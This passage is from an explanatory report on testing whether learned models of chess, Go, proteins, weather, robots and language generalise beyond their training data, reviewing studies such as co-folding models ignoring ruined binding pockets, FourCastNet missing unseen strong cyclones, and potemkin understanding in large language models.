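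Later projects varied the idea. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* first learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, then challenges workers with one rule at a time, so they have a specific guess about the model's abstraction to attack. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 competition that rewarded people for finding photos that leading image classifiers got wrong.

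### What each search needs

| Search | Access | Budget | Validity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move rule in chess | The model's probabilities for possible replies | Up to about 35 seconds per game on one GPU (graphics processor) | The rules of chess |
| Cyclic adversary in Go | Unlimited use of a copy of the network | About 2,200 GPU-days | The final score, and games against amateurs to rule out ordinary skill |
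| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator whose random numbers the evaluator controls | 2,000 simulated runs per two-aircraft encounter | The distance between the aircraft, and a realistic model of disturbances |
| Beat the Machine | The classifier's answers and confidence | Up to 50 cents per error, plus the judges' time | Trusted judges |

Access to a model matters less once someone has found a failure. The original cyclic adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The human player did much better using only an understanding of the attack. An evaluator could therefore search an open model for failures and test them on a closed one.

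The validity check needs more care than in an ordinary test, because a search can succeed by exploiting a flaw in the check as readily as a flaw in the model. False endings in chess, premature passes in Go and random web pages from dishonest workers all earned a reward without revealing the kind of error the researchers most wanted to find. Evaluators should read a sample of the failures before reporting the count. Even a valid count doesn't measure how often users will encounter the error, as the section "What can such tests not show?" explains.

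A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were safe or whether their search had missed a failure. An evaluator who had tried only the board-probe rule on the Lichess chess model would have seen the model fail in 6% of games, and would not have known that a different rule would make it fail six times as often.

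## Do models of the physical world follow its laws?

Chess has exact rules, so a program can check every move a model makes. Models of nature are harder to check, because scientists often know nature's laws only approximately or can't calculate their consequences exactly. But they can still use known science to work out what a model should predict. A molecule should leave a protein's pocket that no longer has room for it, and a hurricane's winds should match its pressure. Researchers have tested protein and weather models this way, much as Vafa and colleagues used Newton's law to test their orbit network.

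### Proteins with a ruined pocket

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Each residue has a side chain, and side chains differ in size, charge and attraction to water. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, where the surrounding side chains hold them in place.

A co-folding model predicts the protein's shape and the small molecule's position together. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 puts the molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.)

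Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such predictions depend on the forces that hold the molecule. They began with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of its residues have side chains within 3.5 ångströms of the ATP, and the researchers replaced all eleven in three ways:

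- *Glycine* has almost no side chain. This change removes most of the attractions, including the positive charges that hold ATP's negatively charged phosphates.
- *Phenylalanine* has a bulky side chain that repels water, so eleven of them fill the pocket.
- *Dissimilar residues* differ as much as possible from the originals in polarity and volume.

For the last change, they used the Miyata distance between two residues,

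d = √((Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)²),

where Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume, and σₚ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of those differences. Alanine, which is small, became tryptophan, which is large, at a distance of 4.23.

They gave each version to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. On the natural protein, the models' errors ranged from 0.2 ångströms (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 ångströms (RoseTTAFold All-Atom). The last column of the table comes from a physics simulation, discussed below.

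| Residues in CDK2's pocket | Where the models put ATP | Chance that ATP is bound, by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | In the right place | 61% |
| All glycine | Almost the same place, in all four models | 42% |
| All phenylalanine | In or near the pocket, and entirely inside it for two models | 0% |
| Dissimilar | Still in the pocket, in much the same position | 0% |

In several predictions for the last two versions, atoms overlapped, which is physically impossible.

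All four models had CDK2 with ATP in their training data, so they might have memorised it. The researchers therefore repeated the test on MEK1 with a drug-like molecule, a structure that none of the models had trained on. Three models placed the molecule correctly in the natural protein and kept it in nearly the same position after every change. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced it even in the natural protein, so its results on MEK1 show little.

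The largest run tested only AlphaFold 3, applying the three changes to 285 complexes of a protein and a small molecule. More than half of the positions it had predicted correctly stayed the same after each change. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the share within 2 ångströms of the original measured position fell from 78% to between 42% and 52%, so AlphaFold 3 responds to the pocket, but much too weakly.

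### What is the right answer for a protein nobody has measured?

Most of these altered proteins have no measured structure, so nobody knows where the molecule would go. Masters and colleagues addressed this with funnel metadynamics, a simulation that calculates the forces between atoms and adds a force so that the molecule enters and leaves the pocket many times. The share of time it spends inside, after correcting for the added force, estimates the chance that it is bound.

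The simulations support two of the three CDK2 tests. ATP never stays in a pocket full of phenylalanine or dissimilar residues, but in the glycine version it is still bound 42% of the time. There, it keeps several contacts with the protein's backbone, and nothing blocks its way in. Predicting that ATP stays bound is therefore defensible for that version, even though the researchers had expected it to leave.

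The simulations also change the conclusion from another test, in which researchers added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time to weaken its binding to an enzyme. Chai-1 moved the glucose away too early, after the first methyl group. In the researchers' own simulation, glucose with one methyl group is still bound 81% of the time, and this drops to 6% only with the second. The researchers nevertheless describe Chai-1's response as the expected one.

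Simulations have errors of their own, and the published results cover CDK2 and the glucose enzyme but not MEK1 or the 285 complexes. Still, a modest error in the simulated forces is unlikely to turn 0% into reliable binding, and we know without a simulation that two atoms can't occupy the same space.

The format of the question is also a problem, because a co-folding model has to put the molecule somewhere and has no way to report that it doesn't bind. If the molecule has no proper place to go, the original pocket may be as good a guess as any. A low confidence score could flag such cases, but the share of unchanged positions in the 285-complex run hardly depended on confidence, so someone screening drugs couldn't rely on the score to catch these errors.

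The likely cause is that the models apply a rule about natural proteins too widely. Besides the protein's own sequence, most co-folding models receive an alignment (a set of related sequences from a database) and sometimes the known structures of similar proteins. If only a few residues change, the database search probably returns the same relatives. Close relatives in nature usually do have similar pockets, because natural selection tends to remove versions that don't work, but that selection hasn't acted on a protein that a researcher has deliberately broken.

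### Changing almost half of a protein

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) took 200 proteins released after AlphaFold 3's training data ended, half of them with no close relatives in that data. They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 70% of the residues with the most disruptive substitutes they could choose, favouring the middle of the chain, which is more likely to lie in the protein's core.

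The TM-score rates the similarity of two protein shapes from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 usually means that they have the same overall fold. By this measure, AlphaFold 3's predictions for single-chain proteins still had the original fold on average after 40% of residues were replaced. Deleting 10% of the residues also left the predicted fold intact for most of these proteins. The results were no different for proteins with relatives in the training data than for those without, so memorising particular proteins can't be the whole explanation.

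The model's average confidence was 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20% replaced. Both are above 0.6, which researchers often treat as high confidence. The surfaces where chains meet were more sensitive, and about half of them no longer matched the original prediction with 20% replaced.

ESMFold, which doesn't use an alignment, changed its predictions far more, with a sharp change between 20% and 40%. This fits the idea that the alignment keeps AlphaFold 3's predictions from changing. The researchers had reused the original alignments in their main test, which could have caused the result, so they also generated new ones for the altered sequences. AlphaFold 3's predictions then changed slightly less. The researchers hadn't used known structures as templates, so templates can't explain the result either.

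However, the test compares each prediction with the same model's prediction for the natural protein, so it measures only how much the prediction changes. A model that changed its predictions drastically after any mutation would score well. ESMFold is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on natural proteins, and nobody checked whether the shapes it predicted for the mutants were right. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify their mutants by experiment, though they think it very unlikely that so many proteins could tolerate such damage.

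The test that came closest to having a known answer used 15 fold-switching proteins, which experiments have shown to take more than one shape. The residue replacements were concentrated in regions known to trigger the switch, but AlphaFold 3 mostly kept its original prediction until 40% of the residues were replaced.

They also found that AlphaFold 3's confidence in its prediction for a single-chain protein rises with the protein's similarity to the best matching structure available before the training cutoff (correlation 0.39). They take this as a sign that confidence partly reflects familiarity, which is probably true but not necessarily a fault. If predictions are more accurate for familiar shapes, a well-calibrated score should be higher for them too.

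### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

An AI weather model learns from past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and it repeats that prediction step to make longer forecasts. Most of these models contain no equations of motion. They usually train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

Climate scientists call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but stronger than any on record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans artificially by removing strong storms from the training data of the weather model FourCastNet. They made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015. A lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and a cutoff of 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly separates Categories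 3 to 5 from weaker tropical cyclones.

| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Rand | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong storms |
| noWP | Samples with such a low pressure in the tropical Western Pacific |
| noNA | Samples with such a low pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

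They trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set, starting from different random parameters. They tested the resulting 25 models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. A storm counted as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

The models trained on the full set forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak, but the noTC models failed. When a noTC forecast began while the storm was still weak, the predicted pressure fell normally for about a day, then levelled off and barely dropped below 980 hPa. When the storm was already below 988 hPa at the start, the noTC models predicted that it would weaken, back toward the range in their training data.

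In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Its pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all of the 255 forecasts from each of the full and Rand sets, but stayed above 980 hPa for five days in every noTC forecast. An emergency planner relying on the noTC forecasts would have prepared for a much weaker storm, with no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

The Rand models did about as well as the full ones, so the smaller amount of data didn't cause the failure. Matched controls like this are useful for validating other tests too. The failure also didn't show up in ordinary scores. The full, Rand and noTC models were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms, and noTC predicted the *paths* of the strong storms about as well as the full models. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate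 simulations, so errors there barely affect a global average.

The failure was specific to tropical cyclones rather than to low pressures in general. The noTC data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but training on them didn't help the model with tropical cyclones. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, and the relation between pressure and wind is different.

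Training on strong storms from another ocean did help. The noWP and noNA models forecast that every tested storm would intensify in the basin whose strong storms were missing from their training data, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, noWP did about as well as the full models. FourCastNet had therefore learned something about strong tropical cyclones that wasn't tied to a place, even though its inputs implicitly reveal the location.

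### Winds that don't match the pressure

In a mature cyclone, the inward push from the pressure difference is nearly balanced by the outward effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, this gives

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where g is gravity, Z is the height at which the air pressure has a chosen value, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the circling wind and f depends on latitude. For example, take a wind of 50 metres per second 100 km from the centre of a storm at 20° north. The surface of constant pressure should then slope upwards by about 2.8 metres per kilometre. If a forecast had only half that slope, the matching wind would be about 35 metres per second.

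Sun and colleagues found that this balance held in ERA5 for the Category 5 storms but broke down within about 200 km of the centre in FourCastNet's forecasts. The full models were no better at maintaining the balance than the noTC models, although they forecast the storms' strength much more accurately. So the broken balance doesn't explain why noTC failed, and forcing a model to obey the equation might not help it forecast unseen storms.

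Real storms also depart from exact balance, so *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) compares a model's departures with those in a physics-based forecast and in analyses of the real weather. The comparison also depends on the level of detail, and AI models tend to produce smoother fields than their grids allow. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) smoothed ERA5 to match and found that GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather were then about as close as ERA5 to geostrophic balance, a simpler version of the equation without the V²/r term. That result concerns large weather systems, so it doesn't contradict the finding about the cores of cyclones.

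Models also differ, and errors can build up during a forecast. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) calculates the excess geostrophic imbalance, for which zero is ideal. After ten days, it was 0.17 metres per second for HRES, the European weather centre ECMWF's main high-resolution physics-based forecast. It was 2.08 for GraphCast, 28.79 for FuXi and −0.50 for NeuralGCM, which combines learned parts with physics.

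A more direct test is to correct one variable and see whether the others improve. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) inserted temperature fields into four models and measured how much the winds improved. Near the equator, the error in one wind component fell by about 52% in Aurora and 31% in Prithvi WxC. This is good evidence that these models link temperature to wind, because the test did not correct the wind itself.

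### Disturbing a steady atmosphere

Earlier experiments gave a more favourable picture of what AI weather models learn. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, worked with Pangu-Weather, which had also trained only on ERA5. They started from the average atmosphere for a season and made it stand still by subtracting the change the model would otherwise predict. If N is the model's one-step forecast and x̄ is the average state, the next state is

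x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − (N(x̄) − x̄) + f,

where f is any steady push that the experimenter adds. With no push and no disturbance, x stays at x̄, so any movement is a response to what the experimenter did. The training data contained nothing as smooth as this average state.

In the model, local disturbances spread outwards at realistic speeds. The researchers had expected them to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented it. Steady heating in the tropics produced the pattern of winds that theory predicts, and a disturbance over the North Pacific grew into realistic storms and fronts.

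The hardest test started with an area of low pressure about 5 km up and completely still air, a state that is badly out of balance. After one hour, the air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise, and by six hours it was blowing almost parallel to the lines of equal height, as balanced winds do. A Foucault pendulum at that latitude takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn, so the timing is plausible.

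They also added weak low-pressure systems to the tropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hPa faded, and stronger ones grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour from the air, a stronger one decayed, as a real storm would.

The agreement is qualitative, since Hakim and Masanam chose the tests subjectively and did not run them on a physics-based model for comparison. The same model, Pangu-Weather, fails a different test. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances can grow until they change the weather everywhere (the "butterfly effect"). *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather strongly damps small random disturbances in its first step, and cites earlier work that found no butterfly effect in the model.

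These results need not contradict the cyclone experiment. The disturbances were in an unfamiliar setting, but their strength was familiar because Pangu-Weather had trained on strong hurricanes. A model can learn how wind responds to pressure within the range of its training data and still be wrong beyond that range.

### Have newer weather models overcome the problem?

In April 2024, Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The highest value there in the training data of three newer models, GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi, was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast and AIFS still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

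The researchers distinguish between extrapolation, where the models could have learned about extreme rain in Dubai from weaker rain there, and "translocation", where they could have learned from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere. The training data contained many such storms. The evidence favours translocation, and the researchers found no sign of extrapolation. This evidence is weaker than that from the FourCastNet experiment, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms would have taken too much computation. The researchers relied instead on fine-tuning with altered data and on measuring which parts of the map influenced the forecast.

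*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines every case in 2020 where the weather at a grid point beat its record for that month, including 162,751 heat records. HRES, a physics-based model, predicted these records better than the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost all lead times, although most of the AI models were better at predicting average weather. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The researchers conclude that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

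Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this compares two different kinds of forecast. Suppose there is a 25% chance that tomorrow will reach 42 °C and a 75% chance that it will reach 36 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict the average, 37.5 °C, even if it has the probabilities exactly right, so it will not predict that a 40 °C record will be broken. HRES simulates one possible future, so it will sometimes predict a new record.

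A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the European centre's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. The share was 9% to 17% for FGN and 11% to 21% for GenCast, two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. *Beyond the record* (2026) likewise challenges the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

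This objection seems right about the records, but it doesn't explain the cyclone result. The full and noTC versions of FourCastNet had the same training objective, so predicting averages would have weakened the predicted storms in both. The records are also local, and a temperature that breaks a record in one place may be ordinary in another. A model could therefore predict many records by translocation and still fail on an event stronger than anything of its kind anywhere.

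Newer models are clearly better at forecasting cyclones that resemble those in their training data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN predicted the storm's location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. The peak winds it predicted were still too weak, but the relation between wind and pressure was close to the one in the reference data, with a rank correlation of −0.83, against −0.88. FGN's training scores each variable separately, so it didn't directly reward getting this relation right. A rank correlation shows only that storms with lower pressure tend to have stronger winds, so FGN could order the storms correctly and still get the wind speed wrong for every one.

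None of these newer forecasting studies repeats the experiment of training a model from scratch without strong storms. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) comes closest. It withheld 96 extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, from a rainfall generator's training data, and the generator still produced storms in the excluded range. Its task was easier than a forecaster's, though, because the researchers told it to produce an extreme storm.

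Evaluators who need more extreme cases may also be able to make them. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would make it head towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. If such a search uses a learned model, evaluators should check the result with a physics-based model before treating it as a valid test case.

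### Robots that fail in the wrong place

Engineers want to test robots in learned simulators because tests on real hardware are slow and need supervision. The program that controls the robot, called a policy, chooses an action. The simulator then generates the next camera image, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually judge a simulator by whether policies succeed about as often in it as in reality. A simulator could pass that test even if policies fail in it in different ways than they do in reality, and a developer would then repair the wrong part of the policy.

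*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined how and where policies fail. The main experiment used RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot, as the reference. Five policies attempted each of 20 tasks 50 times in RoboTwin, for 5,000 runs, and then did the same in seven learned simulators. Two experts labelled each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. They also marked the stage at which the task went wrong. Smaller sets covered a one-armed simulated robot and a real humanoid robot.

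In another test, the researchers looked for the point at which a policy stops working. They moved, turned or resized an object in small steps until they found 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions where the policy's success rate in RoboTwin differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then remeasured the rates with new random seeds so that lucky runs wouldn't inflate the differences.

Even in RoboTwin, policies don't fail the same way every time, so the researchers also repeated the reference runs to measure how much disagreement chance alone would cause.

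| Measure | Seven learned simulators | Repeated reference runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation of policies' success rates | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of how often policies fail at each stage | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Right direction of change when an object moves | 49% to 69% | 100% |
| Right direction when it turns | 26% to 59% | 95% |
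| Right direction when its size changes | 29% to 76% | 100% |

The simulator DW05 best illustrates the danger of relying on success rates. Its success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference, by far the highest of the seven simulators, but its correlation for the stage of failure was only 0.05. The other six had success-rate correlations of 0.26 or less, so an ordinary evaluation would already have given reason to distrust them.

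In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. One policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of reference runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In the learned simulator DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer relying on DreamDojo would have worked on placing blocks, even though the policy's main problem was grasping the small one.

Small changes to a scene caused large errors in the learned simulators' predictions. When the researchers turned a bottle by another 20 degrees, one policy's success rate in RoboTwin fell from 100% to 0%. Of the seven learned simulators, four predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

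Zhang and colleagues also report that 95.2% of the simulators' predictions for the 60 pairs understated the size of the change. However, even random predictions would usually be too small, because the researchers had selected pairs with large changes and no simulator can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. The direction of change is better evidence, although the scoring counts a prediction of no change as wrong, so a simulator guessing at random could score below 50%.

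## What do such tests show about large language models?

Nobody outside the companies that build large language models can list what those models trained on, so evaluators can't be sure which cases are unfamiliar. They have developed four designs that partly avoid this problem. They ask a model to use a concept it has just defined, they change a familiar rule, they place the model in an invented environment, or they have it write a simulation, which they then compare with the original.

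A highly capable model can still misapply what it has learned in specific ways. Some gaps that these tests revealed have closed in the leading models of late 2026, most clearly in learning the rules of unfamiliar games. Other gaps remain or have not been retested. Models change quickly, so a score is hard to interpret without its date.

### Can a model use the concepts it defines?

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The model then failed to produce a rhyme, and correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme. We would expect anyone who can explain the scheme to be able to apply it.

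One argument starts from why exams work for people. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but that is enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and also write faulty haikus, so a wrong answer to one question reveals the other mistakes.

To make this precise, let an interpretation f of a concept label every relevant statement or example x as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f* be the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

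if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who passes the keystone must therefore understand the concept. But a language model may have an interpretation outside F, one that no person would hold. It could then answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. The model's exam score would still predict its score on similar questions, but not how well it will use the concepts.

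One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce examples that met given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The literature examples included poems from competitions held after the models' training had ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled Reddit posts for psychological biases.

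After defining a concept correctly, models still failed 40% of both the generation and the editing tasks. The published failure rate for classification is 0.55, but it is scaled so that random guessing, which gets half the answers wrong, scores 1. The models therefore got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong.

The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example and then, in a separate query, to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini about 1.5%. But consistency didn't guarantee correct use. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but failed 52% of the editing tasks.

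In a further, automated test, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. Mancoridis and colleagues report a "lower bound" of 0.62 on the rate of potemkins. They reason that an unexpected grade means the model made a mistake in either the answer or the grade. That is sound, but 0.62 is again a doubled figure. About 31% of the grades were unexpected, and some of those could be slips unrelated to the model's understanding of the concept.

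The argument is weakest in its claim about people. The researchers did not measure how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks. They only give examples of errors that, in their judgement, a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Most teachers have met students who can recite a definition but can't apply it. The researchers accept that a definition alone may not be enough. They tried adding correctly answered classification questions to the keystone, but this helped only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model also answered all ten further questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance on each question would do so for only about 35% of concepts.

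All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and there appears to be no published rerun on models from 2026, so the rates describe only older models. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap in newer systems. It gave ten systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an inaccurate manual for AlienCode, a small programming language invented for the test. For example, the language silently alters numbers, so a command to print 100 prints 127, and a command that picks items from a list counts from one, although the manual says zero. The systems ran programs to discover the real rules. They then had to state the rules and, without running anything, solve 70 new tasks.

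When a system had correctly stated every rule a task required, it solved the task only 73.4% of the time. This needn't be a failure of understanding, since a system that gets each step right 94% of the time would solve a five-step task about as often. The systems also solved 34.6% of the tasks that required a rule they had stated incorrectly. A model's explanation of a rule can therefore make it seem better or worse at using the rule than it is.

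### What happens when a familiar rule changes?

The second design keeps a task but changes an assumption that almost never varies in the training data. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in ordinary arithmetic but 62 in base 9, where columns carry at nine instead of ten. The procedure is otherwise the same, and a model that has learned only the base-10 version will predictably answer 61.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), the best-known study of this kind, altered eleven tasks. For example, it changed the number base for addition and the starting position for judging chess moves. According to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*, GPT-4's accuracy at addition was over 95% in base 10 and below 20% in base 9.

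The study checked whether the models understood the changed rule. For example, a model working in base 9 might be asked which number follows 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so its errors can't all come from misreading the instructions. In most cases, the models also did better than chance on the altered tasks, which suggests that they had some general ability as well as habits tied to the usual version. MIT News compares the models unfavourably with a calculator, which works in any base. This standard is demanding, because people who add well in base 10 would probably also make more mistakes in base 9.

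Later studies have found smaller gaps, though they used different tasks and models, so the figures below don't form a trend.

| Date | What changed | Model | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Addition in base 9 instead of base 10 | GPT-4 | over 95% | under 20% |
| October 2025 | Rules that contradict known facts | A model with 7 billion parameters | 74.8% | 41.2% |
| October 2025 | The same | A model with 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 36.0% |
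| June 2026 | Altered values in data tables, hardest questions | GPT-5.4-Mini | 77.0% | 58.1% |

The two results from October 2025 come from *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), and the last row comes from *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026). The second study altered only the data, keeping the wording of each question and the steps needed to answer it. GPT-5.4-Mini had no gap when it only had to look up a value, but the gap was 10.1 percentage points on questions of intermediate difficulty and 18.9 on the hardest. The model can evidently read an altered value, but each extra step may be another point where it uses memorized data instead.

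Results also depend on how the evaluator poses the change. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input, and an input of 3 gave 7. A model must infer that the hidden number was 4 before it can work out that an input of 5 would have given 9. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that the reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect when they only had to predict the effect of a change in code, but scored less than half when they first had to infer a hidden value from an observed result. An evaluator who asks only the easier kind of question could conclude that a gap has closed when part of it remains.

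A model shown an altered image of something familiar can describe the usual version instead of what is in the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked models to count the pieces on altered chess starting positions. Three reasoning models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini) scored above 26%, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored below 10%.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, left the rules alone and made the positions less familiar. They used three sets of 500 positions:

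- openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
- positions after ten random moves by each player that don't occur in the database
- boards with both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

All the tested models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, proposed illegal chess moves much more often as the positions became less familiar. Balogh and Jelasity found the same weakness in networks trained only on chess.

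The paper's other main result is that without extended reasoning, the models play no better than chance on the random boards. This is less convincing, because the scoring treats an illegal move as the worst possible blunder, but the random player used for comparison chooses only among legal moves. A model could play well whenever its moves were legal and still score no better than the random player. Pleiss and colleagues also ran most of the models at their lowest reasoning settings, and GPT-5 did better when it reasoned for longer.

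For models from later in 2026, the clearest evidence comes from a condition in *ExplorationBench* that gave the systems all the true rules at the start. In its second world, AlienLogic, a formal proof system with 24 altered rules of inference, all ten systems solved between 95.7% and 100% of the tasks, so the changed-rule gap has nearly closed in formal proof. In AlienCode, scores ranged from 28.6% for Hy4 preview to 85.2% for Claude Opus 5. It is unclear how much of that shortfall comes from the changed rules, because writing programs in an unfamiliar language without running them is difficult anyway, and the study never gave the systems the same tasks under the rules in the manual.

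A model can accept a changed premise and still go wrong in working out its consequences. *The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) tests models with open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact were different. GPT-5.5 scored 64.62 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.11. GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise back to the familiar version at a rate of 14.5%, and left gaps in its causal reasoning at a rate of 49.3%.

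### Learning how an unknown world works

The third design doesn't tell the model the rules. Warrier and colleagues, whose grid worlds served earlier as an example of altering a simulated environment, call their two-phase procedure WorldTest and their set of worlds AutumnBench. In the exploration phase, the agent can click on cells, press arrow keys, wait, or reset the world. In the test phase, it faces one of three tasks, which makes 129 tasks across the 43 worlds:

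- *Masked-frame prediction:* the agent watches a sequence with parts of the grid hidden, and chooses from six options what the hidden part of the last frame contains.
- *Change detection:* one of the world's rules changes partway through, and the agent must report the first moment when something happens that the old rules wouldn't produce. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
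- *Planning:* the agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

People did better than the five models, all from 2025, on every type of task (the human score is the 80th percentile for each problem, a choice discussed in the next section). They also explored differently. Suppose a block moves just after you click a switch. It might have moved anyway, and the simplest way to find out is to reset the world and wait. People spent about 12.5% of their actions on resets and another 12.5% on waiting, while every model spent less than 7% on the two combined. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds, though for o3 this was true of only 3.

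People also tended to repeat similar actions before and after a reset, as an experimenter would when changing one thing at a time. The longest sequence of actions shared by the two periods averaged 0.64 of the maximum for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an association and that nobody has shown more resets would have raised the models' scores.

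The models' written reasoning showed a second problem, especially in masked-frame prediction. It sometimes included a statement that observations contradicted the rules the model had inferred minutes earlier in the same session, but the model still applied those rules.

The results are limited because each model had only one attempt at each problem and its scores depended on the wording of the prompt, though the gap between people and models stayed large with every wording tried. The researchers also argue that more computing power won't be enough, because scores rose steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive in only 25 of the 43 worlds. But the five models come from four developers and differ in much more than cost. A world is also counted as gaining nothing from more computing if the score drops even once from one model to the next most expensive.

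### From under 1% to 100%

No one seems to have published AutumnBench results for newer models, but ARC-AGI-3 tests similar skills. Its 135 handmade games have no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

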